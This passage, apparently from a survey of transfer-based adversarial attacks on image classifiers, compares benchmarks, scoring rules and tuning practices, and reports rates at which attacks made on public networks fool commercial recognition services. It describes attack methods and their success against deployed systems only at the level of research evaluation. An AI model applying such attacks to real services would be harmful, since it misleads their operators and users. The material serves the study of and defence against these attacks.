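Randomised smoothing has a similar minimum of 26.2%, probably for the same reason. The two minimums together add five percentage points to every attack's average over the benchmark's 13 targets and defences, so the attacks look more alike than they are.

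### Resizing, cropping and saving

A deployed classifier usually resizes and crops an image before classifying it. A standard ResNet-50, for example, resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. Li and colleagues found that earlier researchers often fed adversarial images directly to the target model, or only resized them to its input size.

For I-FGSM images made on a ResNet-50 at a budget of 8/255, restoring each target's own preprocessing raised average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. The transfer rate therefore fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, a drop of only 1.6 percentage points but about one in eight transfers. Other source models and attacks gave similar results.

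Resizing weakens a perturbation because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are mostly alike, so averaging changes the photograph little. A perturbation often switches between its positive and negative limits from one pixel to the next, so averaging partly cancels it. A new pixel halfway between one changed by +8 and one changed by −8 has no change. If the signs were completely random, enlarging a 224-pixel image to 256 pixels would reduce the perturbation's root mean square size by about a third. Real perturbations lose less because they have some larger-scale structure.

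Cropping then removes the outer 23% of the enlarged picture and any perturbation there. The enlargement also makes the remaining pattern larger relative to the network's filters or patches, so it no longer lines up with them as it did on the source model. An attacker who doesn't know the target's preprocessing can't correct for these changes in advance, though random resizing during the attack should make the perturbation less sensitive to them.

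File formats can have a similar effect. Attack software works with fractional pixel values, while ordinary image files store whole numbers. Wang and colleagues note that several studies test the fractional versions, and recommend saving images as PNG or JPEG files before testing. Rounding changes a value by at most half a unit on the 0–255 scale. This is trivial when an attack may change each value by up to 16, but it could erase much of a minimal perturbation. JPEG compression also discards fine detail.

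### Four types of target

Most early papers tested their attacks only on convolutional networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) retested 12 attacks on 18 ImageNet models: four convolutional networks, seven vision transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. Units in a spiking network add up their input over time and send a signal only when the total reaches a threshold. The dynamic networks first process a shrunken version of the image, then process parts of it at full resolution only if the first prediction has low confidence.

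The next table averages their results by model type for a budget of 16/255. The source is a ResNet-50, which is left out of the convolutional average. Each rate is the share of images that fooled the ResNet-50 and also fooled the target.

| Attack | Convolutional | Transformers | Spiking | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 34% | 3% | 45% | 8% |
| TI | 29% | 5% | 48% | 26% |
| MI-FGSM | 52% | 8% | 70% | 20% |
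| IR | 59% | 10% | 60% | 17% |
| SGM | 71% | 16% | 69% | 24% |
| LinBP | 80% | 11% | 83% | 23% |

TI blurs the gradient, IR penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation, SGM gives more weight to the gradient that passes through the network's skip connections, and LinBP leaves out some nonlinear steps when calculating the gradient.

The ranking of the six attacks changes with the type of target model. LinBP is best against convolutional and spiking networks, SGM against transformers, and TI against dynamic networks, although TI is the worst against convolutional ones. IR does better than MI-FGSM on convolutional networks and transformers but worse on spiking and dynamic networks.

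TI's success on dynamic networks fits the explanation of why resizing weakens perturbations, because TI blurs the gradient, which produces a smoother perturbation that loses less when the image is shrunk. Yu and colleagues report results for the dynamic networks at the setting where most attacks other than TI had their lowest transfer rates. Nearly all the attacks transferred better when these networks took more steps.

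The spiking networks' high transfer rates may include ordinary errors. The test used 5,000 photographs that all seven source models classified correctly, but the spiking and dynamic networks and four of the transformers were not among those seven. A photograph that they misclassify even when clean can therefore count as a transfer.

Transfer rates also depend on which version of a target model is used. The torchvision library has replaced the weights of its ResNets with ones trained on more heavily altered images, and Wang and colleagues report that the new versions are more robust. Two studies that both test a "ResNet-50" can therefore get different rates.

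### Three ways to combine 18 targets

Yu and colleagues propose three scores, which they call protocols, to replace averages over a few convolutional networks. Protocol 1 averages the outputs of all 18 models and measures how often the combined prediction is wrong. Protocol 2 counts how many of the 18 each image fools and averages the counts. Protocol 3 is the share of images that fool all 18.

| Source and attack | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 3 |
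|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 2.7% | 4.2 models | 0.10% |
| ResNet-50, DI | 14.2% | 7.0 models | 0.68% |
| ResNet-50, LinBP | 13.4% | 8.3 models | 0.52% |
| ResNet-50, SGM | 21.6% | 7.7 models | 1.22% |
| ViT-B, DI | 36.6% | 9.4 models | 5.56% |

LinBP fools more models than SGM, but SGM leads on the other two scores. LinBP's extra successes are on convolutional and spiking networks. It fools the transformers less often, and they have seven of the 18 votes in protocol 1 and can each prevent a success in protocol 3.

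According to the paper's abstract, no adversarial example transferred to all the models. The protocol 3 results contradict this, since 278 of the 5,000 images (5.56%) fooled all 18 models. Protocol 2's values agree with the individual rates only if they include the white-box result on the source model, so a PGD image made on ResNet-50 fools about three other models on average, not four.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the low scores that researchers have overestimated transfer. The low rates against transformers support this conclusion for attacks tested only on convolutional networks. Protocol 3 provides weaker support because it counts an image as successful only if it fools every model on the list. Adding a model can therefore lower the score but never raise it, and an attacker with a single target doesn't need to fool the others.

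## What do the standard benchmarks fix, and do they agree?

A benchmark runs many attacks on the same images and models with the same perturbation budget, so any difference in transfer rates should come from the attacks. Li et al., Zhao et al. and Wang et al. each built one, and all three found that unequal comparisons had made some newer methods look better than older ones. But the benchmarks often rank individual attacks differently, even when they use the same source model and budget.

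Wang and colleagues' benchmark is a code framework called TransferAttack. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a fourth benchmark, TAA-Bench.

| Benchmark | Models | Images | Budget | Steps | Score | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-Bench, Li and colleagues | 10 as sources and targets, 18 more as targets | 5,000 | 8/255, also 16/255 and an l2 budget of 5 | 100 | Target's accuracy | Over 30 |
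| Zhao and colleagues | 4 CNNs, ViT-B, 11 defences | 5,000 | 16/255, also 8/255 | 10 or 50 | Target's error rate | 23 |
| TAA-Bench, Jin and colleagues | 10 Inception and ResNet models | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 10 |
| TransferAttack, Wang and colleagues | 4 CNNs, 4 transformers, 5 defences | 1,000 | 16/255 | 10, or 300 if targeted | Target's error rate, including clean errors | Over 100 |

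TAA-Bench is a code library whose users set the attack's parameters in a configuration file. Its paper reports no transfer rates, so it gives no ranking to compare with those of the other benchmarks. The library supplies no transformers, so a study that used only its models would not show how weak the attacks are against transformers.

*BlackboxBench* (2023) covers both transfer attacks and attacks that query the target. Its transfer score counts every image for which the target's prediction changes. An image that the target already misclassified therefore counts as a success if the perturbation corrects the prediction, but not if the prediction stays the same.

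Li et al. and Zhao et al. both assume that the source and target models were trained on the same data. Jalwana, Akhtar et al. (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, object that a real attacker may not know the target's training data or how many classes it has. They conclude that the literature doesn't show how strong such attacks really are.

### Equal computation for every attack

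Variance tuning (VT) calculates 20 gradients at each step, on noisy copies of the image, so some of its advantage over I-FGSM could come from averaging more gradients. To test this, Li and colleagues built a baseline with the same kind of noise and number of gradients but without VT's correction to the gradient.

Li and colleagues built similar baselines for IR and for TAIG, which follows gradients averaged along a path towards the image. All three simple baselines transferred better than the original methods on average over the ten source models, and did so with an l2 budget too. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods' success may come mainly from altering the image and averaging gradients, rather than from the ideas their inventors proposed.

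Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem among input augmentation attacks. DI originally used one altered copy per step. The later methods VT, SI (which rescales the pixel values) and Admix (which mixes in another photograph) used several. VT with 20 copies had a 68.6% transfer rate from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, which beat DI with one copy but was almost eight points below DI with 20. In the main tests, which gave every augmentation attack five copies, DI transferred best to all four undefended targets.

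Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's lead to the variety of its altered images, which they measured by how much the alteration changes the source model's score for its top label. The change was 0.23 for DI and below 0.002 for the others. This is consistent with DI ranking first but not with the full ranking, because VT's change was about a quarter of SI's, yet VT transferred better than SI to every undefended target.

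In TransferAttack, many newer methods have lower success rates than older ones. Of the 21 gradient-based methods that Wang and colleagues list after VT, ten have a lower average success rate than VT's 52.7%. Their examples include AI-FGTM (36.3%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%). Of the 15 augmentation methods listed after DEM, which averages gradients over several randomly resized copies, six score at least four percentage points lower than DEM.

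However, Wang and colleagues don't give every method the same amount of computation. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM adjust the momentum and step size without averaging over extra copies, so MI-FGSM, at 38.3%, is a fairer comparison than VT. AI-FGTM still scores lower than MI-FGSM, but AdaMSI-FGM scores slightly higher.

A weak base attack can also make a new method look more effective than it is. NAA estimates how much each unit in a middle layer contributes to the prediction and disrupts the important ones. In TA-Bench, adding NAA to I-FGSM raised the mean transfer rate over ten source models from 8.4% to 27.4%, but adding it to the benchmark's strong combination of momentum and augmentation changed the rate from 57.6% to 57.4%. Adding SGM to that combination still improved transfer from most of the source models it could run on.

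### The same attacks in different benchmarks

The closest match between two benchmarks is in their tests of generators, which have no attack steps or momentum to set. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues (TA-Bench) both tested three generators trained against a ResNet-152, with a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives the figure from Zhao and colleagues first, then the one from TA-Bench.

| Generator | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT-B |
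|---|---|---|---|
| GAPF | 96.6% / 93.8% | 49.2% / 85.4% | 22.9% / 14.2% |
| BIA with random rescaling | 82.3% / 79.7% | 41.6% / 58.8% | 18.7% / 6.0% |
| CDA | 69.4% / 68.5% | 34.4% / 42.8% | 15.9% / 14.9% |

The rates for VGG-19 agree within three points, but GAPF's rates for Inception v3 differ by 36 points. Errors on clean photographs explain part of the gap for ViT-B but not the gap for Inception v3, which classified all the clean photographs correctly in both studies. The two teams may have used different Inception weights, resized the images differently or used differently trained generators, but we can't tell from their papers which of these matters.

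The rankings of augmentation attacks differ more between benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each made the images below on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Inception v3, Zhao | Inception v3, Wang | ViT, Zhao | ViT, Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 69.8% | 57.1% | 36.9% | 27.5% |
| VT | 67.1% | 57.3% | 35.9% | 31.9% |
| TI | 63.0% | 38.9% | 34.5% | 15.3% |
| SI | 61.8% | 52.1% | 29.5% | 24.5% |
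| Admix | 53.4% | 67.7% | 26.5% | 32.5% |

Admix ranks last in one benchmark and first in the other. Zhao and colleagues reduced each attack to its core technique, which for Admix is mixing photographs, and gave every attack five copies and 50 steps. The original Admix also rescales the pixel values and averages over more copies. Wang and colleagues added each augmentation method to MI-FGSM and ran ten steps, apparently with each method's own number of copies.

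TI's fall from third place to last probably has a different cause. Zhao and colleagues shifted the image itself, while Wang and colleagues describe a faster version that blurs the gradient to imitate shifting. Li and colleagues report that shifting the image works better.

DI's success with equal copies is consistent with the TransferAttack results. DI only ties with VT on Inception v3 there, but DEM, which resembles DI with several copies, reaches 91.0% on Inception v3 and 48.2% on the ViT, far above all five attacks in the table.

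Attacks on a network's internal features produce another reversal. FIA, like NAA, disrupts the important features in one layer. ILA starts from a finished adversarial image and enlarges its effect on one layer, while TAP disrupts all the layers. The source model is again a ResNet-50. The TA-Bench column gives the mean rate over nine targets at 8/255, and the others give rates for Inception v3 at 16/255.

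| Attack | TA-Bench | Zhao | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, PGD or MI-FGSM alone | 12.2% | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| FIA | 31.5% | 88.4% | 40.2% |
| NAA | 29.7% | 85.0% | 38.2% |
| ILA | 25.2% | 72.3% | 33.4% |
| TAP | 18.3% | 50.3% | 64.8% |

The first two benchmarks rank the four attacks identically despite different budgets, so the budget is unlikely to explain TAP's lead in the third. The choice of layer might explain it. Zhao and colleagues found that a middle layer of the ResNet-50 worked best and the last layer much worse, and Li and colleagues tuned the layer for every source, whereas TAP doesn't require choosing a layer. The number of steps may also matter, because feature attacks converge slowly and Wang and colleagues stopped after ten steps.

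The budget does matter for DRA, which has the second-highest average of all the untargeted attacks in TransferAttack at 16/255. In TA-Bench at 8/255, the strong combination of momentum and augmentation has a mean rate of 48.9% from a DRA-trained ResNet-50, compared with 64.3% from an ordinary ResNet-50. At 16/255, the DRA-trained model's rate is slightly higher, at 85.3% compared with 84.7%.

DRA's rank also depends on the base attack. At 8/255 with I-FGSM, DRA reaches 51.5% and MoreBayesian, which samples many variants of a retrained source, reaches 36.6%. With the strong combination, MoreBayesian reaches 72.9% and DRA 48.9%.

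Rankings also depend on the target models. In TransferAttack, LinBP and SGM have nearly the same average, 46.6% and 46.5%, but LinBP leads by 14.5 points on VGG-16 and SGM leads by almost 11 on the transformer PiT. SGM also beats LinBP in TA-Bench when ResNet-50 is the source model. Half the targets there are transformers or MLP-Mixer, a related design without attention. The mix of targets doesn't fully explain the rankings, because Zhao and colleagues found LinBP ahead even on the transformer ViT-B, by 40.0% to 31.8%.

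The ranking of attacks can reverse depending on the defence. Zhao and colleagues tested two defences that clean the image before classifying it. CDA succeeded 62.0% of the time against DiffPure, which adds random noise and removes it with an image generator, but 3.9% against NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations. PI, a momentum attack, succeeded 20.4% of the time against DiffPure and 93.3% against NRP. The researchers attribute this to the kind of perturbation each defence learned to remove, with NRP handling smooth patterns well and DiffPure handling fine noise.

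### Tuning on the target models

Many attacks have a setting that strongly affects transfer, such as which layer to disrupt. If researchers try several values and keep the one that works best on their target models, the reported rate partly reflects luck and fitting to those models. A real attacker can't try the values on an unknown target. Testing on new photographs doesn't solve this problem if the target models stay the same.

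Li and colleagues tuned their attack settings on 500 photographs kept separate from the test images, but they used the ten main models to do it. To see whether their conclusions depended on those models, they then attacked 15 others with the same settings.

The strong combination's mean rate fell from 57.6% on the main models to 47.4% on the new ones, while I-FGSM's fell from 8.4% to 6.6%. The combination's rate was still about seven times I-FGSM's, although Li and colleagues had picked the combination by searching for the best results on the main models. Small advantages were less reliable. Adding ILA++, a refinement of ILA, raised the combination's rate by 0.9 points on the main models but lowered it by 0.3 points on the new ones.

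Tuning doesn't explain every such loss. The attack on vision transformers by Wei and colleagues ran with its original settings, yet for images made on DeiT-B, its lead over the combination alone shrank from 16.8 points on the main models to 11.1 on the new ones. LinBP, whose layer Li and colleagues did tune, kept more of its lead for images made on ConvNeXt-B, falling from 14.8 points to 11.7. The new models evidently differ from the main ones in ways that also affect untuned attacks. To isolate the effect of tuning, a study would have to tune the same attack once on each of two separate groups of models and test both versions on both groups.

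### Reporting visibility as well as transfer

All attacks with a budget of 16/255 obey the same limit on each pixel value, but some use much more of it than others or produce more noticeable patterns. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that a transfer rate at a fixed budget gives only half of the comparison. They measured visibility in five ways:

- PSNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the root mean square change grows;
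- SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images;
- ΔE, the average colour difference, adjusted to human colour perception;
- LPIPS, the distance between the two images' features in a neural network;
- FID, which compares the features of the whole set of altered images with those of the originals.

By these measures, almost every transfer attack was more visible than PGD, and the attacks that transferred best tended to be the most visible. The table gives examples at both budgets. Higher PSNR and SSIM and lower LPIPS mean a less visible change. PGD and DI used a ResNet-50 as the source model, and GAPF used a ResNet-152.

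| Attack and budget | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 50.7% | 28.0% | 33.7 | 0.866 | 0.058 |
| DI, 8/255 | 92.6% | 46.4% | 33.4 | 0.864 | 0.062 |
| GAPF, 8/255 | 96.6% | 49.2% | 30.8 | 0.810 | 0.095 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 72.7% | 43.6% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 |
| DI, 16/255 | 99.1% | 69.8% | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 |
| GAPF, 16/255 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 25.4 | 0.641 | 0.250 |

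At either budget, GAPF transfers more often than PGD but is more visible. Better transfer does not always require greater visibility, though. DI transfers far better than PGD at almost the same visibility on every measure except FID, which roughly doubles. GAPF at 8/255 also transfers more often than PGD at 16/255 to all four undefended targets, and it is less visible on every measure except FID. A fairer comparison would adjust each attack's budget until the images are equally visible and then compare the transfer rates.

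Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of altered images, made from ten photographs with the 23 attacks and PGD. The students rated the generators' images lowest for visual quality. They already knew about adversarial examples and saw the images side by side, so the test doesn't show whether an ordinary viewer would notice a single altered photograph.

An attack may also leave a pattern that software can recognise. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 24 methods had altered an image. The ResNet-18 was right 60% of the time, against about 4% for guessing, and identified the generators perfectly. Generators can even be recognisable from the classifier's answers, since the classifier labelled almost all the images altered by CDA "harp".

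### What a paper needs to report

The disagreements between benchmarks point to the details that readers need before they can compare a transfer rate with one from another paper:

- the exact weights of every source and target model, with each target's accuracy on the clean test images;
- the list of test images and the rule for choosing them, as in TA-Bench, whose authors promised to publish the file names;
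- the norm, budget, step size and number of steps, preferably with a curve of transfer rate against steps;
- the number of gradient calculations per image, and results for a simple baseline that uses the same number;
- the base attack, including any momentum or augmentation, and whether the implementation follows the original method or a faster approximation;
- the attack's other settings, such as the layer it disrupts, and the models and images used to choose them;
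- the input sizes, each target's resizing and cropping, and whether the researchers saved the altered images as ordinary image files before testing;
- the scoring rule and a separate rate for each target, with white-box results kept out of the average;
- at least one measure of visibility besides the budget.

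## Do laboratory rates hold for commercial image-recognition services?

Adversarial images made on public networks fool commercial services at measured rates from about 6% to 94%. When researchers try the same attacks on services and on laboratory networks, the rates for services usually fall between those for the easiest and hardest laboratory networks to fool. A service's labels differ from ImageNet's, so each study needs its own definition of success, and that definition can affect the measured rate as much as the attack does.

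### Deciding whether a service was fooled

In most laboratory tests, the source and target models learned the same 1,000 classes from the same photographs. Someone attacking a commercial service doesn't know its architecture, training images, preprocessing, defences or full list of labels. Baidu's service recognises more than 100,000 categories, according to *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025).

Services also tend to return several labels, each with a score. In an example from Mao and colleagues, Amazon's Rekognition labeled a photograph "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three are reasonable, but the one that matches the ImageNet label has the lowest score.

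The simplest rule counts an attack as successful whenever the top label changes. If an attack on a photo of a baseball lifted "Sphere" above "Sports", it would count, even though the service still recognises the baseball. Under this rule the service makes no errors on clean images by definition, but ordinary noise could also change the top label when scores are close. Yang and colleagues use a similar rule for vision-language models. They ask the models for a one-word label, so a switch between synonyms would also count.

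Under a stricter rule, an attack succeeds only if the correct label drops out of the top three or five. Other researchers read the returned labels and judge whether they still fit the picture.

Mao and colleagues listed acceptable labels for each class and ignored labels with low scores. Their cutoff was 50% for Amazon and Google but 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give many labels low scores. A list that omits acceptable labels overstates the attack's success, while one that is too broad understates it. Their list for baseballs includes "sports", for example, so a service could stop recognising the ball and still count as correct. The cutoff can overstate success, because an attack may succeed just by pushing the right label's score below it.

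### Clarifai in 2016

Liu and colleagues were the first to report both untargeted and targeted attacks on an online service whose model, training data and labels they did not know. Papernot and colleagues had already attacked models hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, but they controlled the training data in those tests.

Liu and colleagues submitted 100 clean photographs to Clarifai and judged all the returned labels correct. They then submitted 400 adversarial versions: 100 untargeted and 100 targeted images made on VGG-16, and 100 of each made on four networks together. Most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai, but the paper gives no exact rate. The table shows the targeted results alongside how often the same images made laboratory networks return the exact label the attacker chose.

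| Source | Clarifai's labels don't fit the photograph | Clarifai's labels are close to the chosen one | Exact chosen label in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57% | 2% | 1–2% |
| Four networks | 76% | 18% | 38% |

The 38% is for ResNet-152, an easier target than Clarifai because two of the four source models were also ResNets. Success was defined more loosely for Clarifai. When the chosen label was "rose hip", for example, the service returned "cherry", "branch" and "fruit", which counted as a success. Requiring an exact match would have been too strict, since Clarifai may not have a label for rose hips.

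The images made on four networks also had larger perturbations, with a root mean square change of about 31, compared with 24 for the images made on VGG-16. This may explain part of the rise from 57% to 76%. Liu and colleagues report no test of random noise on Clarifai, but noise about as large as the VGG-16 perturbations caused error rates of 14–33% on their laboratory networks.

### Four services and 36,000 images

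Mao and colleagues ran a much larger test on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Baidu and Alibaba. They took 20 photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes and altered them using 180 combinations of source network, training method and attack. The sources were ResNets of three depths, a VGG-16 and an Inception v3, and the nine attacks included FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The alterations had an l-infinity limit of 0.1, or about 25/255, and sometimes left visible noise.

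The table gives averages over the 162 combinations that used a ResNet. The second column shows how often no acceptable label for the true class remained above the cutoff. The third shows how often the service returned a label matching the source's wrong answer.

| Service | True class missing | Source's wrong class present |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
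| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The services were about equally accurate on clean images, so ordinary errors alone don't explain the differences between them. The label lists and cutoffs might explain them, and Mao and colleagues advise against using the results to rank the services. On the simpler task of telling men from women in photographs, average error rates were 3–12% on the three services other than Google.

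The third column is weak evidence for Mao and colleagues' conclusion that targeted attacks can transfer in practice, which contradicts what Liu and colleagues found with single sources. Most of the attacks were untargeted, and the true class could still be among the returned labels. Accidental matches are also far more likely with nine possible wrong classes than with ImageNet's 999.

The regression by Mao and colleagues implies average success rates of about 21% for FGSM, 14% for PGD and 9% for Carlini–Wagner when the source is a ResNet. Su and colleagues found the same order in the laboratory. These rates are low for such a large perturbation budget. In laboratory tests by Wang and colleagues, FGSM images made on a ResNet-50 with a budget of only 16/255 fooled Inception v3 33% of the time and VGG-16 55% of the time. The rates for commercial services may be lower partly because a service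 has several chances to name the class correctly. The source models may also have been weak, since Mao and colleagues trained or fine-tuned them on only about 4,000 photographs.

Random noise transferred surprisingly well. Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns per photograph until one fooled the source model. The resulting images succeeded 39.1% of the time on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon. The average, 29%, is higher than the 21% for FGSM images made on ResNets and close to the 31% that the regression implies for those made on VGG networks.

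Mao and colleagues conclude that a large l2 change can itself make images transfer. A simpler explanation is that strong noise disrupts these services. If so, much of FGSM's success at this budget may have little to do with the source model. Choosing random patterns that fooled the source model could have raised the transfer rate, so a fair control would use one random pattern per photograph.

### Laboratory findings that didn't carry over

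Simple source models had no reliable advantage against the services. For adversarial images made on ResNets, the choice of service accounted for about 65% of the variation in success rates, and the choice of attack for another 24%.

Averaged over all nine attacks, the regressions imply success rates of about 16% for adversarial images made on VGG networks and 14% for those made on ResNets, whereas Su and colleagues had found VGG clearly in the lead. With FGSM, VGG did lead by ten points, but Mao and colleagues also trained the two groups of source networks differently.

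Raising the Carlini–Wagner confidence parameter κ didn't reliably improve transfer either. This parameter sets how far one label's raw score must exceed the others, but doubling all of a network's scores would double the gaps between them without changing which label it predicts. The gap between the source model's probabilities for its top two labels predicted transfer better.

Pretraining the source model on ImageNet made the true class disappear from the target's output 1.8 percentage points less often, but made the source's wrong class appear there 2.0 points more often. Mao and colleagues argue that a single measure of similarity between source and target can't explain both changes.

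### Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues provide a more direct comparison with laboratory rates. They submitted 100 adversarial images per attack to Google Cloud Vision, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and counted an image as a success if the top label changed. In the table, the CDA and GAPF generators used a ResNet-152 as the source model, and the other attacks used a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Google | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT-B |
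|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 61% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| DI | 65% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| FIA | 74% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% |
| CDA | 86% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% |
| GAPF | 94% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 72.5% |

All six attacks fooled Google less often than VGG-19 and more often than ViT-B. But the differences between attacks were smaller on Google than in the laboratory. DI beat PGD by 26 points on both VGG-19 and Inception v3 but by only ten on Google. Of the 25 attacks and variants in the full results, 16 had rates between 59% and 68%. Each rate is based on 100 images, so it has a margin of error of up to ten points.

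The scoring rule may explain why even PGD did so well. Some of PGD's successes could be swaps between closely related labels, which ordinary noise might also cause. Zhao and colleagues report no noise control for this test, and they caution that the Google figures aren't directly comparable with the others. The generators' lead is more convincing, because the same rule applied to every attack and GAPF beat PGD by 39 points.

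*StyLess* (2023) used the same rule with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 source. An existing attack that combines momentum with input augmentation changed Google's top label 75.6% of the time, and the paper's own method changed it 85.2% of the time. With this many photographs, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

Targeted attacks can also work on Google's service. *Everywhere Attack* shows one image that the service labelled "American lobster", the class the attacker had chosen, with a confidence of 0.89. A few successful examples are not enough to estimate a success rate.

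### Tests in 2025

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports transfer rates on commercial services close to laboratory rates. It tested three attacks designed for transformers, using a ViT-B as the source and 50 images that the services originally classified correctly.

| Attack | Baidu | Alibaba | Laboratory CNNs | Laboratory ViTs |
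|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGR | 78% | 78% | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| GNS | 76% | 74% | 74.6% | 80.0% |
| FPR | 86% | 80% | 83.8% | 84.7% |

Every service rate is within six points of the corresponding laboratory averages. With 50 images, each rate has a margin of error of about 10 to 12 points, so the test could miss a moderate difference, but it rules out a very large drop in transfer for these attacks.

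*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of four Chinese services on clean and adversarial images. Two of the services were right on less than half of the clean images, so some of their errors on adversarial images can't be credited to the attack. Correcting for ordinary errors, as with the adversarially trained model earlier, lowers MI-FGSM's transfer rate on Tencent from 75% to about 47%.

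The next table gives the corrected rate for each service. The last two columns give uncorrected laboratory rates for images made on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. At each step, PGN and GGS average gradients from 20 points near the image, and GGS uses each gradient to choose the next point.

| Attack | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | Huawei | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 45% | 47% | 39% | 61% | 54.9% | 11.8% |
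| MI-FGSM with variance tuning | 56% | 51% | 51% | 27% | 71.2% | 31.3% |
| PGN | 73% | 63% | 70% | 47% | 91.3% | 49.7% |
| GGS | 81% | 70% | 78% | 66% | 95.9% | 60.2% |

Most of the service rates fall between the laboratory rates for DenseNet-121 and ViT-B, and attacks that do better in the laboratory generally do better on the services too. The comparison is approximate because Niu and colleagues don't name the source model for the service test. If they used their three-network ensemble, transfer to the services was weaker than in the laboratory, where GGS images made on that ensemble fooled DenseNet-121 98.0% of the time and PiT-B 94.6%.

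MI-FGSM fooled Huawei's service 61% of the time, which is out of line with the other results. NI-FGSM, a close variant of the attack, did about as well as MI-FGSM on the other three services but fooled Huawei's only 23% of the time. The 61% could be a misprint, or the service could have changed between tests.

Two other tests on Baidu are harder to interpret. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* reports a lead of at least five percentage points over competing attacks, whether success meant a wrong top label or the right label missing from the top five. But it used 60 images, so a five-point lead is only three images. *DP-TRAE* (2025) changed the top three labels for 92% of 50 images, but its attack could also query Baidu and adjust the perturbation, so the 92% doesn't measure transfer alone.

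### Services change over time

Tests of the same commercial service in different years may involve different models, because a company can replace its model without telling users. Mao and colleagues cite Amazon's statement that Rekognition keeps learning from new data. A laboratory that keeps a network's weights can repeat a test on the same model years later.

Attacks on Alibaba's service succeeded about 6% of the time on average in the 2022 paper and 45–81% of the time in the 2025 tests by Niu and colleagues. The service didn't necessarily become easier to fool, because the attacks, source models, photographs and scoring rules also changed. The 2025 attacks were generally much stronger, even though they were usually allowed to change each image less.

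*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that its adversarial images fooled commercial vision-language models, and that a screenshot of any of them is enough to mislead reverse image search. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tests image-moderation services with simple changes not optimised against any model, which would be a useful control for transfer studies. If researchers sent a service clean, simply altered and adversarial copies of each photograph in the same session, they could separate the attack's effect from the service's ordinary instability and reduce the risk of a service update distorting the comparison.
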